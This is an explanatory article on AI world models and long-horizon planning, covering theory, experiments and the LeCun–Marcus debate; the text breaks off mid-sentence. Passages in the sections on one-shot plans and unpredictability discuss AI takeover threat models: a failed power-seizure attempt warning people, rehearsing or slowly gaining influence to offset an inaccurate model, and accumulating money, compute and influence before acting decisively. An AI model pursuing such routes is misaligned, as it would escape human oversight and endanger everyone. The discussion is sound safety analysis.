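# World-model accuracy and long-horizon planning by AI agents

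## What a world model is and what a long plan asks of it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an agent's stored or implied knowledge of how the world changes when the agent acts. An agent is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates a computer. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) made the idea influential in modern machine learning, and researchers in robotics, video generation and language modeling have since used the term in somewhat different senses.

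An agent can perform well even when its world model seems to be wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks that gave good directions across Manhattan, but the street map those directions imply looks little like the real one.

Findings like these bear on the argument that AI could not carry out a catastrophic plan because it does not understand the world. In October 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of a threat to humanity "complete B.S." and said that language models lack planning and an understanding of the physical world, TechSpot reported. In a January 2026 interview quoted by New Savanna (2026), he said that such models "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do. But he has also warned that an agent acting without the ability to predict the consequences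 "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). These positions are compatible because an AI that cannot plan a catastrophe could still cause an accident.

Researchers with a higher opinion of language models also judge understanding by whether a system has a world model. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said in 2023 that language models understand the world "to some extent" because they build sufficiently complex models of it. But poor understanding implies harmlessness only if a long and dangerous plan requires an accurate model of the whole world. Whether it does depends on what "accurate" means and on what the agent can observe while carrying out the plan.

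### States, transitions and models

A town with five junctions is enough to fix the vocabulary. Junction B lies north of A, and C lies east of A. D completes the square, east of B and north of C. The last junction, E, lies east of D and has no other street. Traffic runs both ways on every street, so a driver has ten possible moves:

| From | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | – | – |
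| B | – | D | A | – |
| C | D | – | – | A |
| D | – | E | C | B |
| E | – | – | – | D |

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. Here it is the junction where the driver is and, if streets sometimes close, which streets are closed. A transition is a move from one state to another after an action, and each transition has a probability. If driving east from B normally leads to D but the car stalls one time in twenty, the driver reaches D with probability 0.95 and stays at B with probability 0.05.

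*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of the true transition probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. These probabilities are written P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. A copy of the table above is a perfect world model for this town. It can leave out the houses and trees because a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, as Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu also distinguishes the state from the observation, which may reveal only part of the state. For example, a driver at A cannot see a barrier on the far side of B.

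Some researchers use "world model" in a weaker sense. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that a network represent the present state. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network turns camera images into motor commands, and the activity in between encodes the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. This is like a dot that marks the car's position in the town. A planner comparing routes it has never driven needs to know where the streets lead, which the dot doesn't show.

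Researchers usually look for a represented state with a probe, which is a simple classifier or formula trained to read a fact, such as a position, from a network's internal activity. A good probe result does not show that the network predicts well. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced a system that learns to steer a point through two rooms joined by one door. A probe recovered the point's position from two versions of the network with a score above 0.997 out of 1 for each, but one version's loss in predicting what came next was 36 times the other's.

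World models also differ in where they come from. An explicit world model is a component that designers build deliberately. Ha and Schmidhuber, for instance, trained a large network to model the environment and then a small controller to act using that model. Engineers can query such a component directly and compare its predictions with what happens. An implicit world model is not designed, so researchers have to infer it from a trained system's behavior or internal activity. The main example is language models, whose training text is full of actions and their consequences. Zhu suggests that learning to predict the next word may therefore also teach them something about how the world responds. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, describe language agents as having this kind of model, with the same network choosing an action and predicting its effect.

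People disagree about what would count as finding an implicit model because nobody can point to one. Li and colleagues mention a program that correctly predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, and they want evidence from inside the network. Vafa and colleagues and Richens and colleagues judge a system by its outputs. Some disagreements over whether a network "has" a world model result from this difference in what people accept as evidence.

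### What "accurate" can mean

Fidelity is how closely a world model's predictions match the real world. A single fidelity score can hide important errors, because it depends on which predictions are averaged and how their errors are weighted. If a bridge collapses under one car in a thousand and the model predicts a zero chance of collapse, the numerical error is only 0.001, but the model has ruled out the outcome a driver would most want to know about.

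The simplest check of a world model is to compare the next state it predicts, given a state and an action, with what actually happens. Suppose a courier drives from A to E and back every day, by way of B and D both times. The courier knows the six moves on this route, out of the town's ten transitions, and nothing about C. Every prediction the courier makes at work is still correct. The courier has local competence, which means acting well in the situations an agent actually meets, whatever it believes about the rest, but lacks global accuracy, which is fidelity across all states and actions, including those the agent rarely meets.

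Coherence is a separate property. A coherent agent treats two routes to the same state as equivalent, and treats different states as different. Suppose a navigation program learned from lists of past directions. After "north, east" the car is at D, and the program correctly allows east, south and west. After "east, north" the car is again at D, but the program leaves out the street to the west. It correctly recommends east both times, so a test that checks only recommendations would miss the error. The program could also make the opposite mistake and confuse B with D. Both have a street to the east, so the mistake would show only after the car goes east, which leads from B to D but from D to a dead end, E.

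Vafa and colleagues prove that, in a world with definite states and rules, a model that correctly identifies every permitted and forbidden move after every possible history has captured the world's whole structure. An incoherent model must therefore misjudge at least one next move after some history, but the usual tests may not cover that move.

A model can also be coherent and false. A visitor has an old map showing a lane from C to E that has since been built over. The map is coherent because it shows the same streets leading out of C however the visitor got there, and it includes all ten real transitions. But the lane would make the trip from A to E two moves instead of three, so a planner that searches for the shortest route will choose one that is blocked. High average accuracy does not guarantee a usable model either. A map that omits only the move from D to E is right about nine of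 the ten transitions but is useless for getting to E, while the courier, whose model is right about only six, delivers every day.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, builds this gap into its definitions. A predictor answers one-step questions, with no guarantee that the answers still make sense when chained together. A simulator's chains of predictions must stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the proposed actions change, and respect the laws of the domain. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, describes a measure aimed at the same gap, the share of action sequences succeeding inside the model that also succeed in reality. The visitor's two-move route would lower the old map's score on this measure. The share stays high in structured environments and falls in open-ended ones unless the predictions are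 tied to real observations.

Singh's two-room experiment shows that one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to planning performance. Singh compared three versions of the system on the same tasks, with goals 25 or 100 frames ahead and 50 steps to reach them. The left column gives error relative to assuming that nothing moves, which would score 1.

| One-step error | Nearer goals reached | Farther goals reached |
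|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

For the nearer goals, better prediction went with better planning. For the farther ones, the worst predictor was easily the best planner. The other two tended to overshoot and finished, on average, farther from the goal than random movement did, so the model with the lowest one-step error would have been a bad choice for the longer task. This is weak evidence about causes, because it comes from three versions of one small system. The worst predictor was also the only one that used one past frame instead of three, and Singh could not separate that difference from the difference in accuracy.

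### Horizon and feedback

The horizon of a plan is the number of dependent steps between its start and its goal. The drive from A to E has a horizon of three, since each move starts where the last one ended. A thousand deliveries that don't depend on one another make a long job with a short horizon. Richens and colleagues use a related count, the number of sub-goals that an agent must achieve in order. In their example, a maintenance robot can repair a machine through a fixed series of actions that must all come out right, or it can find an engineer and report the fault. Finding the engineer may take more walking, but it is a single sub-goal.

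Now suppose a barrier blocks the street between B and D. An agent with an open-loop plan fixes every step in advance and carries them all out without looking at the results. It leaves A with the list "north, east, east", reaches B, and gets no farther. An agent with a closed-loop plan revises its steps as it observes the results. At B it sees the barrier, goes back to A, and reaches E through C and D, in five moves instead of three.

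The detour is easy for an agent that knows the whole table. The courier, who knows nothing about C, has to explore, but the town is so small that a wrong turn wastes only a minute or two. Exploration would be a poorer substitute for knowledge if a wrong turn could wreck the car. If the barrier stood between D and E, no one could get through, even with a perfect map and close attention.

Language agents can be open-loop or closed-loop. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists HuggingGPT as open-loop because it plans all its tasks from the user's first request and does not adjust the plan during execution. Some systems combine the two. In the robot experiments of *VLCP* (2026), a model that takes in images and text writes the code that controls a robot. In the open-loop condition, the model looked only once, at the start. Its code kept reacting at every step,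 but the model never rewrote it, and the robot succeeded in 3.5% of trials. When the model looked again and rewrote the code every 50 steps, the robot completed roughly ten times as many tasks.

Feedback helps only if the agent lets it override the prediction. Song and Cai describe an agent that tries to open a door, predicts that the door is now open, and does not check. The door is still shut, so the agent's plan to enter the next room fails, and even then the agent may keep relying on the false belief. Such an agent could use observations throughout but behaves much as if its plan were open-loop.

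An agent can also plan how it will respond to feedback it has not yet received. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, give the example of a short route with two passages, one of them blocked. A planner that compares fixed sequences rates "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately. Each may well fail, so the planner may prefer a long, safe road. A planner that can consider "enter, then take whichever passage is open" has reason to choose the short route. Replanning after every observation does not fully correct the fixed-sequence planner's mistake, because it has already used the wrong estimate to choose its first step.

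Chu and colleagues also distinguish between using a world model inside a feedback loop and revising the model itself. Turning back at the barrier changes the driver's plan. If the driver also crosses the street off the map, that revises the model, and tomorrow's route will go by way of C from the start.

Some argue that an agent without an accurate world model will fail at long plans, because the model's errors build up or occur at a decisive step. Others argue that an agent able to reach a wide range of long-horizon goals must already contain an accurate model, whether or not anyone built one in. Still others argue that an agent can complete a long plan while being wrong about much of the world, if it acts well in the situations it meets and corrects itself from feedback.

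## The case that long plans fail without an accurate model

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are the best-known defenders of the view that an agent needs a reliable world model to carry out long plans. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that any system acting in the physical or digital world needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions", as Nam reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He asked how anyone could otherwise be sure that the system would act safely or finish its task. In Gamble's interview, *AI for the Real World*, he told an investor in his company that predicting consequences is "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable" and that language models are "completely incapable"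 of it. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning largely consists of manipulating symbols, but said that in everyday planning language models are "just never going to get there".

In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun says that agents built on language models go straight from the present state to an action and cannot predict what the action will do. AMI Labs wants its agents to predict where many possible sequences of actions would lead and search among them for one that accomplishes the task.

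Neither man asks for a model of the whole world. LeCun lists "world simulators" and "digital twins" among the things a world model should not be. Detailed predictions become inaccurate or require too much computation at long range, so he wants planners to predict in less detail the further ahead they look. In his example, someone in a New York office plans a trip to Paris. The top level of the plan covers getting to the airport and choosing an airline, and the next covers going down to the street and finding a taxi. The traveler can deal with obstacles and traffic later.

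Marcus's mid-2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of things in some part of the world. They can leave a lot out, he wrote, but they have to be trustworthy. The courier in the five-junction town meets this standard on the daily route. The standard is harder to meet when a plan leads somewhere unfamiliar, as a plan to do something unprecedented must.

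Marcus's main evidence came from chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but tried to make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 model to play illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus argued that language models can play the opening because their training data contains many examples of it, but go wrong later because they don't keep track of the board. He also cited an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. Claude announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

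These examples are from 2025, and Marcus has since revised part of his view. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 99% with a test setup adapted to the model. It did this partly by writing a compact description of each puzzle, including the positions of its parts and what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building explicit world models, as he had long urged, but added that "THE key question" was how robust this ability is. The result is evidence against LeCun's claim that language models are completely incapable of predicting consequences, although a puzzle with fixed rules is much easier to model than a city or a government.

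LeCun and Marcus draw nearly opposite conclusions about safety. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. LeCun also argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule. He thinks better safeguards can contain the risk of cyberattacks, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. Marcus wants the current agents taken off the market. After Anthropic disclosed an incident involving its agents, Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compared such agents to cars with defective brakes.

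LeCun's reassurance is also limited in time and scope. He writes in his slides that there is "no question that machines will eventually surpass humans", and Brown University quoted him as saying that researchers might, at the very best, be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. He also makes an exception for coding, where he thinks language models already work well. A plan carried out mostly through software would fall under that exception, and his usual evidence, that robots cannot do housework that a ten-year-old can, has little bearing on such a plan.

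### How errors compound

LeCun also argues that language models accumulate errors because they write one word at a time and base each word on the ones before it, including any mistakes. Duke University's *The agentic surge* (2026) says that a small error that would only be a typo in a conversation could result in a deleted database when an agent makes it.

If an agent gets each step of a plan right with probability p, and every step has to be right, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step plan and about a 0.004% chance of completing a 1,000-step plan.

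| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

By this formula, an agent that makes mistakes one-tenth as often can follow a plan ten times as long with about the same chance of success. An agent that seems unable to complete a 1,000-step plan may therefore need only a modest improvement to do so.

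The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Suppose instead that an agent has a false belief that ruins every step of one task in a hundred, and it makes no mistakes in the other 99. It is still right at 99% of its steps, but it completes 99% of its tasks, however long they are. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, so a per-step average isn't enough to predict how they will do on a long plan.

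The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If an agent is 99% reliable at each step and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do any harm, it has the same chance of success as an agent that is 99.9% reliable. But errors that come from a false belief are the hardest to repair, because the agent is likely to repeat the mistake when it tries again and may not recognize it as a mistake. The clustering of errors that makes long plans look more feasible in the previous example therefore also makes correction less effective.

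Finally, the formula treats every step as a bottleneck transition, a step that every successful route must pass through. In most plans, only some steps are bottlenecks. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps are, and the agent can recover from mistakes at all the others, 99% reliability per step gives it a success rate of about 82%. Anyone who uses the compounding argument against a particular plan needs to say how many of its steps are bottlenecks.

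### How prediction errors add up

While the formula above applies to mistakes in acting, the simulation lemma, which goes back to the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, applies to mistakes in prediction, even if those mistakes aren't independent.

Suppose an agent has a fixed rule for choosing its action in each state, and we compare what happens when it follows this rule in the real world with what its world model predicts. Suppose also that, for any state and action, the model's probability for any set of possible next states is within ε of the true probability. If the car in the example town stalls one time in twenty and the model gives stalling a probability of zero, the error for that transition is 0.05.

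If a real run and a predicted run start in the same state, the agent takes the same action in both for as long as their states match. During that time, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε, so the random outcomes can be paired so that both runs move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the chance that the runs have separated. After t steps this chance is at most tε, so the predicted probability of being in any given set of states is off by at most tε.

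Let the agent earn a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on the state it has reached. The two runs earn the same while they are together and can differ by at most 1 per step once they have separated. The expected reward at step t is therefore off by at most tε. Adding this up over a horizon of H steps gives

ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2 ≈ εH²/2.

With ε = 0.001, the error in predicted reward is at most about 5 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and about 500 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore makes the bound about a hundred times as large. This growth is the main mathematical basis for the claim that a small modeling error can ruin a long plan.

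But the result is only an upper bound. The actual error comes near it only if the runs rarely meet again after separating and the agent loses nearly all later reward once they separate. In the example town, one run might reach D through B and the other through C, after which they agree again. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Once H exceeds 2/ε, the bound is larger than the total reward available, so it provides no information.

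The proof uses ε only at states the real run visits before the two runs separate, so errors at other states don't matter. For example, the courier's ignorance of junction C has no effect on predictions about the usual route. Chu and colleagues note that an agent's own experience tends to improve its model in the regions that matter most for its decisions.

Choosing between plans is harder than predicting the result of one, because the agent has to know something about each option. A courier choosing between two routes, for example, has to know something about both. If an agent can misjudge the reward of any plan by up to Δ, the plan it picks can be as much as 2Δ worse than the best one, because it may overrate the plan it picks by Δ and underrate the best plan by Δ.

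### How planners exploit their own errors

Searching through many plans makes this problem worse. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, each with a true 10% chance of success. Its model's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 26%, and the agent will pick that plan because its error happened to be large and positive. With only ten plans, the same model's highest estimate would typically be about 18%, so searching more plans leads to a more exaggerated estimate.

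The visitor's old map of the example town misleads a planner in the same way, because it still shows a lane that no longer exists, and that lane looks like a shortcut.

*GRASP*, a 2026 paper by Psenka, Rabbat, LeCun and colleagues, shows how planning with a learned world model can fail. It studies planners that start with a sequence of actions, use the model to predict the final state, and adjust the actions to bring that state closer to the goal. The model is a neural network trained on a narrow range of states, and outside that range a tiny change in the state can produce a large change in the prediction. An optimizer that is free to adjust states can easily find one from which the model wrongly predicts that the goal has been reached.

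Their own planner, GRASP, adjusts imagined states as well as actions, but it ignores the model's signals about how a change in state would affect the next prediction. It relies on the signals about actions, which are more reliable because training covers the possible actions densely. It also periodically runs the whole plan through the model from the start to keep the imagined states within reach. They compared GRASP with three other planners on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. CEM samples many action sequences and concentrates on the best, gradient descent adjusts the actions step by step, and LatCo searches over imagined states as well as actions.

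| Horizon | CEM | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 26.2% |
| 70 | 7.8% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 10.4% |

GRASP succeeded 59% of the time at 40 steps. If its risk of failure were the same at every step, it would have succeeded about 35% of the time at 80 steps (0.59 × 0.59), but it succeeded only 10.4% of the time. The simple compounding formula, which assumes a constant risk, can therefore overestimate success as well as underestimate it.

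Part of this decline comes from the search rather than the model. Longer plans are harder to find, and gradients tend to explode or vanish as they pass through many successive predictions. At 60 steps GRASP did more than three times as well as CEM, so a better search made up for some of the difficulty. Psenka and colleagues list replanning during execution as future work, so the figures are best read as evidence about plans made in advance.

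LeCun recommends agents that plan by search, but search can exploit a model's errors, a problem that agents going straight from state to action don't have. Search-based agents therefore need either a more accurate model or a planner that can detect which of the model's predictions are unreliable.

### When there is only one try

Feedback helps little if the first serious mistake ends the plan. A driver can safely find out whether a street is closed by driving to it, but not whether a bridge will hold by driving onto it. If a plan depends on a step that cannot be undone, the agent has to predict the result of that step correctly before acting, and success on the other steps cannot make up for a mistake there.

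This argument seems especially strong for an attempt to seize power. A failed attempt would warn people, who could shut the system down and look for others like it. Nobody has taken over the world with an AI before, so the decisive step would also be unlike the situations in the agent's training data, and the agent would have the least evidence where it most needed an accurate model.

An agent could try to make up for an inaccurate model by rehearsing, by testing parts of the plan on a small scale, or by choosing a plan with fewer irreversible steps. Rehearsal helps only if it resembles the real situation, so the agent still needs an accurate model to design it. Small tests and more reversible plans do reduce the need for accuracy. For example, a plan to gain influence slowly might never put everything at stake at once.

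Even when a plan depends on one decisive step, the agent needs an accurate model of that step. Someone cracking a safe has to understand the lock and the alarm, but can be wrong about nearly everything else in the building. The argument also shows only that long plans based on an inaccurate model are likely to fail. An agent may still attempt one if it overestimates its chances, as planners that search hard tend to do, and a 5% chance of catastrophe is a serious danger to everyone else.

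### When the world is too unpredictable

The arguments so far concern flaws in the agent's model, but long plans could also fail because the world is hard to predict. In a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing 3-dimensional chess*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that the long-term future is so unpredictable that an AI's greater skill at planning would bring it little advantage.

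In a chaotic system such as the weather, measuring the present much more precisely extends useful prediction only a little. Suppose small errors double every week. A forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more precise gains only about ten weeks of useful prediction, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If politics and the economy are like this, an AI could have a far better model than any human and still not predict much further ahead.

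Barak and Edelman added that AI systems may become far better than people at tasks with short horizons, such as writing software, but that people would have such systems working for them. An AI with long-term goals of its own would then have to compete with people whose AI systems had the same short-term abilities, and its long-range planning would not be good enough to give it the advantage. They also doubted that AI systems would develop long-term goals in the first place.

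One critic replied that an agent can prepare for the future without predicting it. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that could not foresee the next decade would still have good reason to accumulate them. This might not alarm anyone, because ordinary ambitious companies do the same. Once the AI had enough power, it could act decisively over a short horizon. The critic thought that even worse-than-human long-term planning might be enough.

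The critic also questioned the line between short-term and long-term goals. A system could write the best plan it can for a company's long-term profit, carry out the first step, and then write a new plan. Each of its tasks would be short, but over the years it would behave like an agent pursuing profit. Such a system might also seize control without having planned to, if its growing resources made this the easiest way to complete its current task. Barak and Edelman's side objected that a system able to predict how useful control would be should have included it in its earlier plans. That is true if the system has good foresight, but a system with poor foresight could come upon the opportunity by surprise, and it is harder to watch for a plan that does not yet exist.

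The essay's defenders asked why an AI would be better at accumulating power than ambitious people with AI assistants. The critic agreed that such people might succeed too, but called this misuse, a different problem from an AI with goals of its own. The defenders replied that the same remedies, including coordination between governments and the threat of retaliation, might work for both problems, provided that the AI was not much more capable than the people and systems opposing it. The argument had shifted from how far ahead anyone can predict to how capable the AI would be relative to its opponents. If an AI gained a large lead in short-term abilities, or if the people opposing it could not rely on their own AI systems, Barak and Edelman's argument would be much less reassuring, however unpredictable the world was.

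## The case that a capable agent must already contain an accurate model

The arguments so far are that long plans will fail if the world model is flawed. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from successful agents instead, and proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long goals must already contain an accurate world model, even if nobody built one in. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need one and can use the world itself as its model.

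If the theorem applied to real AI systems, it would settle many arguments about whether they understand the world. A system that achieved nearly all the long-horizon goals people set it would have to contain a good model of its environment, so people could not rely on ignorance to limit a broadly capable agent.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Given the same goal and history, it always takes the same action. The five-junction town meets these conditions, even if cars there sometimes stall.

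A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. Richens and colleagues measure the agent's failure rate, δ, relative to the best any agent could do. For example, if stalls limit even a perfect driver to a 60% chance of achieving a goal, a driver with δ = 0.1 must have at least 90% of that, or a 54% chance.

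The theorem requires this level of success on every goal of depth n or less. The proof needs it on only about n either-or goals for each transition, but it needs this for every transition the model is to cover, including those in parts of the world the agent would not normally visit.

### How choices reveal a model

Suppose a driver at A can meet a goal in either of two ways. The driver can turn east first and then make 20 attempts to drive east from B, with the car stalling at most k times in total. Or the driver can turn north first and then make 20 such attempts, with the car stalling more than k times. The driver can take as long as necessary to return to B between attempts. The first turn doesn't affect the odds of a stall, but it commits the driver to one of the two options.

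If the car stalls one time in twenty, the chance of no stalls in 20 attempts is about 36%, and the chance of at least one is 64%. When k is 0, a perfect driver therefore turns north, choosing the goal of more than k stalls. When k is raised to 1, the chance of at most one stall is 74%, so the driver turns east, choosing the goal of at most k stalls. An observer who sees only the first turns can infer from the switch at one stall in 20 attempts that the probability of stalling is about 5%.

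An imperfect driver's choices give nearly the same information. With δ = 0.1, the driver may pick the worse option only if that option's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. Neither of these choices is that close, so the driver must get both right. More attempts allow finer distinctions, but they also produce more choices that are close enough for an imperfect driver to get wrong.

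Repeating the procedure for every transition recovers the whole table of probabilities from the agent's choices, without any look at its internal activity.

### How accurate the model must be

Let P be the true probability of a transition and N the number of attempts. The number of times the transition occurs has a mean of NP and a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). If the agent switches options at k*, then "k* or more" and "k* or fewer" must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or about 47% when δ = 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from a mean, then places k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of NP. Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate k*/N. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, returning to the starting state and getting the required result, and the first turn adds one more, so n = 2N + 1. The result is

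|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with δ = 0.1, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Transition with P = 0.5 | Transition with P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.0047 |

At a depth of 100, the possible error for the one-in-a-hundred transition is larger than the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's condition. The possible error falls below the probability only at a depth of about 220. For a one-in-a-thousand event, such as the bridge collapse in the earlier example, the depth must be about 2,200. Broad competence at fairly long goals therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about rare disasters, including rare ways its own plan could fail.

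An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent at goals of depth 1,000 must have about as accurate a model as one that succeeds nine-tenths as often at goals of depth 112.

The bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen. If cars in the example town never stalled, any agent that met the condition would have to know all ten possible moves exactly. The courier does not meet the condition, because some goals involve going to junction C, which the courier knows nothing about.

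### Agents that want only immediate results

The theorem implies almost nothing about goals with a single sub-goal, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents seeking only immediate outcomes don't need a world model. Suppose east is the only direction that leads from B to D. A driver at B who wants to be at D after one move should go east whether the car stalls 5% or 60% of the time, so we can't infer the chance of stalling from the driver's choice.

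The general proof uses a world in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good whatever the transition probabilities are, so even a perfect record of choices is compatible with any value of any one of them. An agent in this world could still have a model, but its success would not be evidence that it does.

This limits what skill at each step can show about an agent. Someone with a map could guide the driver through a long journey by saying which way to turn at each junction. The pair would complete a long plan, but only the person with the map would need to know how the steps fit together.

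### Recovering models from imperfect agents

Real agents do well at some long goals and fail completely at others, which violates the theorem's condition. To test how much this matters, Richens and colleagues built a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random moves, then tried to recover the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the either-or questions. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

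| Moves in training | Questions of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model from the better-trained ones. Deeper questions improved the recovered model up to a depth of about 50. Beyond that they made little difference, probably because the remaining error was the agent's own, which deeper questions can't correct.

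The experiment is a good test of the questioning method but a weak test of the theorem's main claim. Recovering each agent's world model from the agent's choices alone was a real achievement. But the researchers had given each agent an explicit one to plan with, so they already knew there was a model to recover. A stronger test of the claim would use agents trained only to act.

Richens and colleagues hope people can use such methods to check the plans of agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. But even this tiny environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to ask about, and they leave methods that work at a larger scale to future research.

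### Agents that randomize or cannot see everything

The original proof covers only agents that never randomize and always see the full state. Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

Without knowing any of the probabilities, an agent can succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent if it flips a coin to choose an option in every either-or goal and then pursues that option perfectly. The result for randomizing agents therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and its bound on the error is looser. With δ = 0.1, P = 0.5 and goals of depth 99, the bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

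The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. With no time limit, a driver in thick fog who turns at random will eventually reach B and drive east from it as many times as the goal requires, so no other strategy does better. Only the first turn requires knowledge. The driver has to judge which option is more likely to succeed, and judging correctly for every k requires knowing the probability of stalling.

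Cifuentes points out that two features of the setup produce this result. First, the goals refer to the true state, so the driver can achieve one without noticing. If they referred to what the driver observes, a driver who saw only fog could succeed without knowing anything about the streets. Second, slow success counts as much as quick success. If it counted for less, wandering would no longer be the best strategy and the result might fail. Most real plans have deadlines, so the extension is less relevant to them than its title suggests.

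Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Each of the original either-or goals allows a huge number of sequences, because "at most ten stalls in 50 attempts" covers every order in which the stalls could occur. The simpler goals allow only two. For example, a driver might choose between a single attempt that must end in a stall and a run of attempts that must all succeed. If the car stalls 5% of the time, a perfect driver chooses the run if it has at most 58 attempts and the stall if the run is longer. This makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a claim about agents with extremely broad abilities, although an agent must still handle such goals for every transition.

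### World models in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that if an agent never randomizes, chooses its action from the current state alone and is suboptimal, then no bound below 100% on its failure rate holds at every depth.

The proof applies the compounding argument to the theorem's measure of success, which is how often an agent achieves a goal compared with the best possible agent. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 99% as often as the best possible agent. A longer goal can require it to achieve the first goal many times, returning to the start each time. With 11 repetitions, the agent succeeds less than 90% as often, and with 230, less than 10% as often.

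The result is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which applies at any fixed depth, but it weakens their conclusion that an agent with any failure rate below 100% must have an extremely accurate model if its goals are long enough. An imperfect agent's failure rate usually rises as its goals get longer. If its success relative to the best possible agent falls by 1% with each additional sub-goal, the bound is tightest at a depth of about 100, where the possible error for a transition with P = 0.5 is about 0.12. Beyond that depth, the agent succeeds too rarely for longer goals to tighten the bound. If the agent loses only 0.1% per sub-goal, the possible error falls to about 0.04.

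Lu and colleagues therefore study one transition at a time. They note that a web task may depend on a few bottleneck transitions, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting an order, and that errors elsewhere may not matter. Their test offers the agent a choice between making a transition happen exactly r times in N attempts and making it happen exactly r + 1 times. If the agent's choices over all values of r fit the true probability closely enough, they certify the transition. For an agent with a failure rate below one half on these questions, the error in the recovered probability is at most

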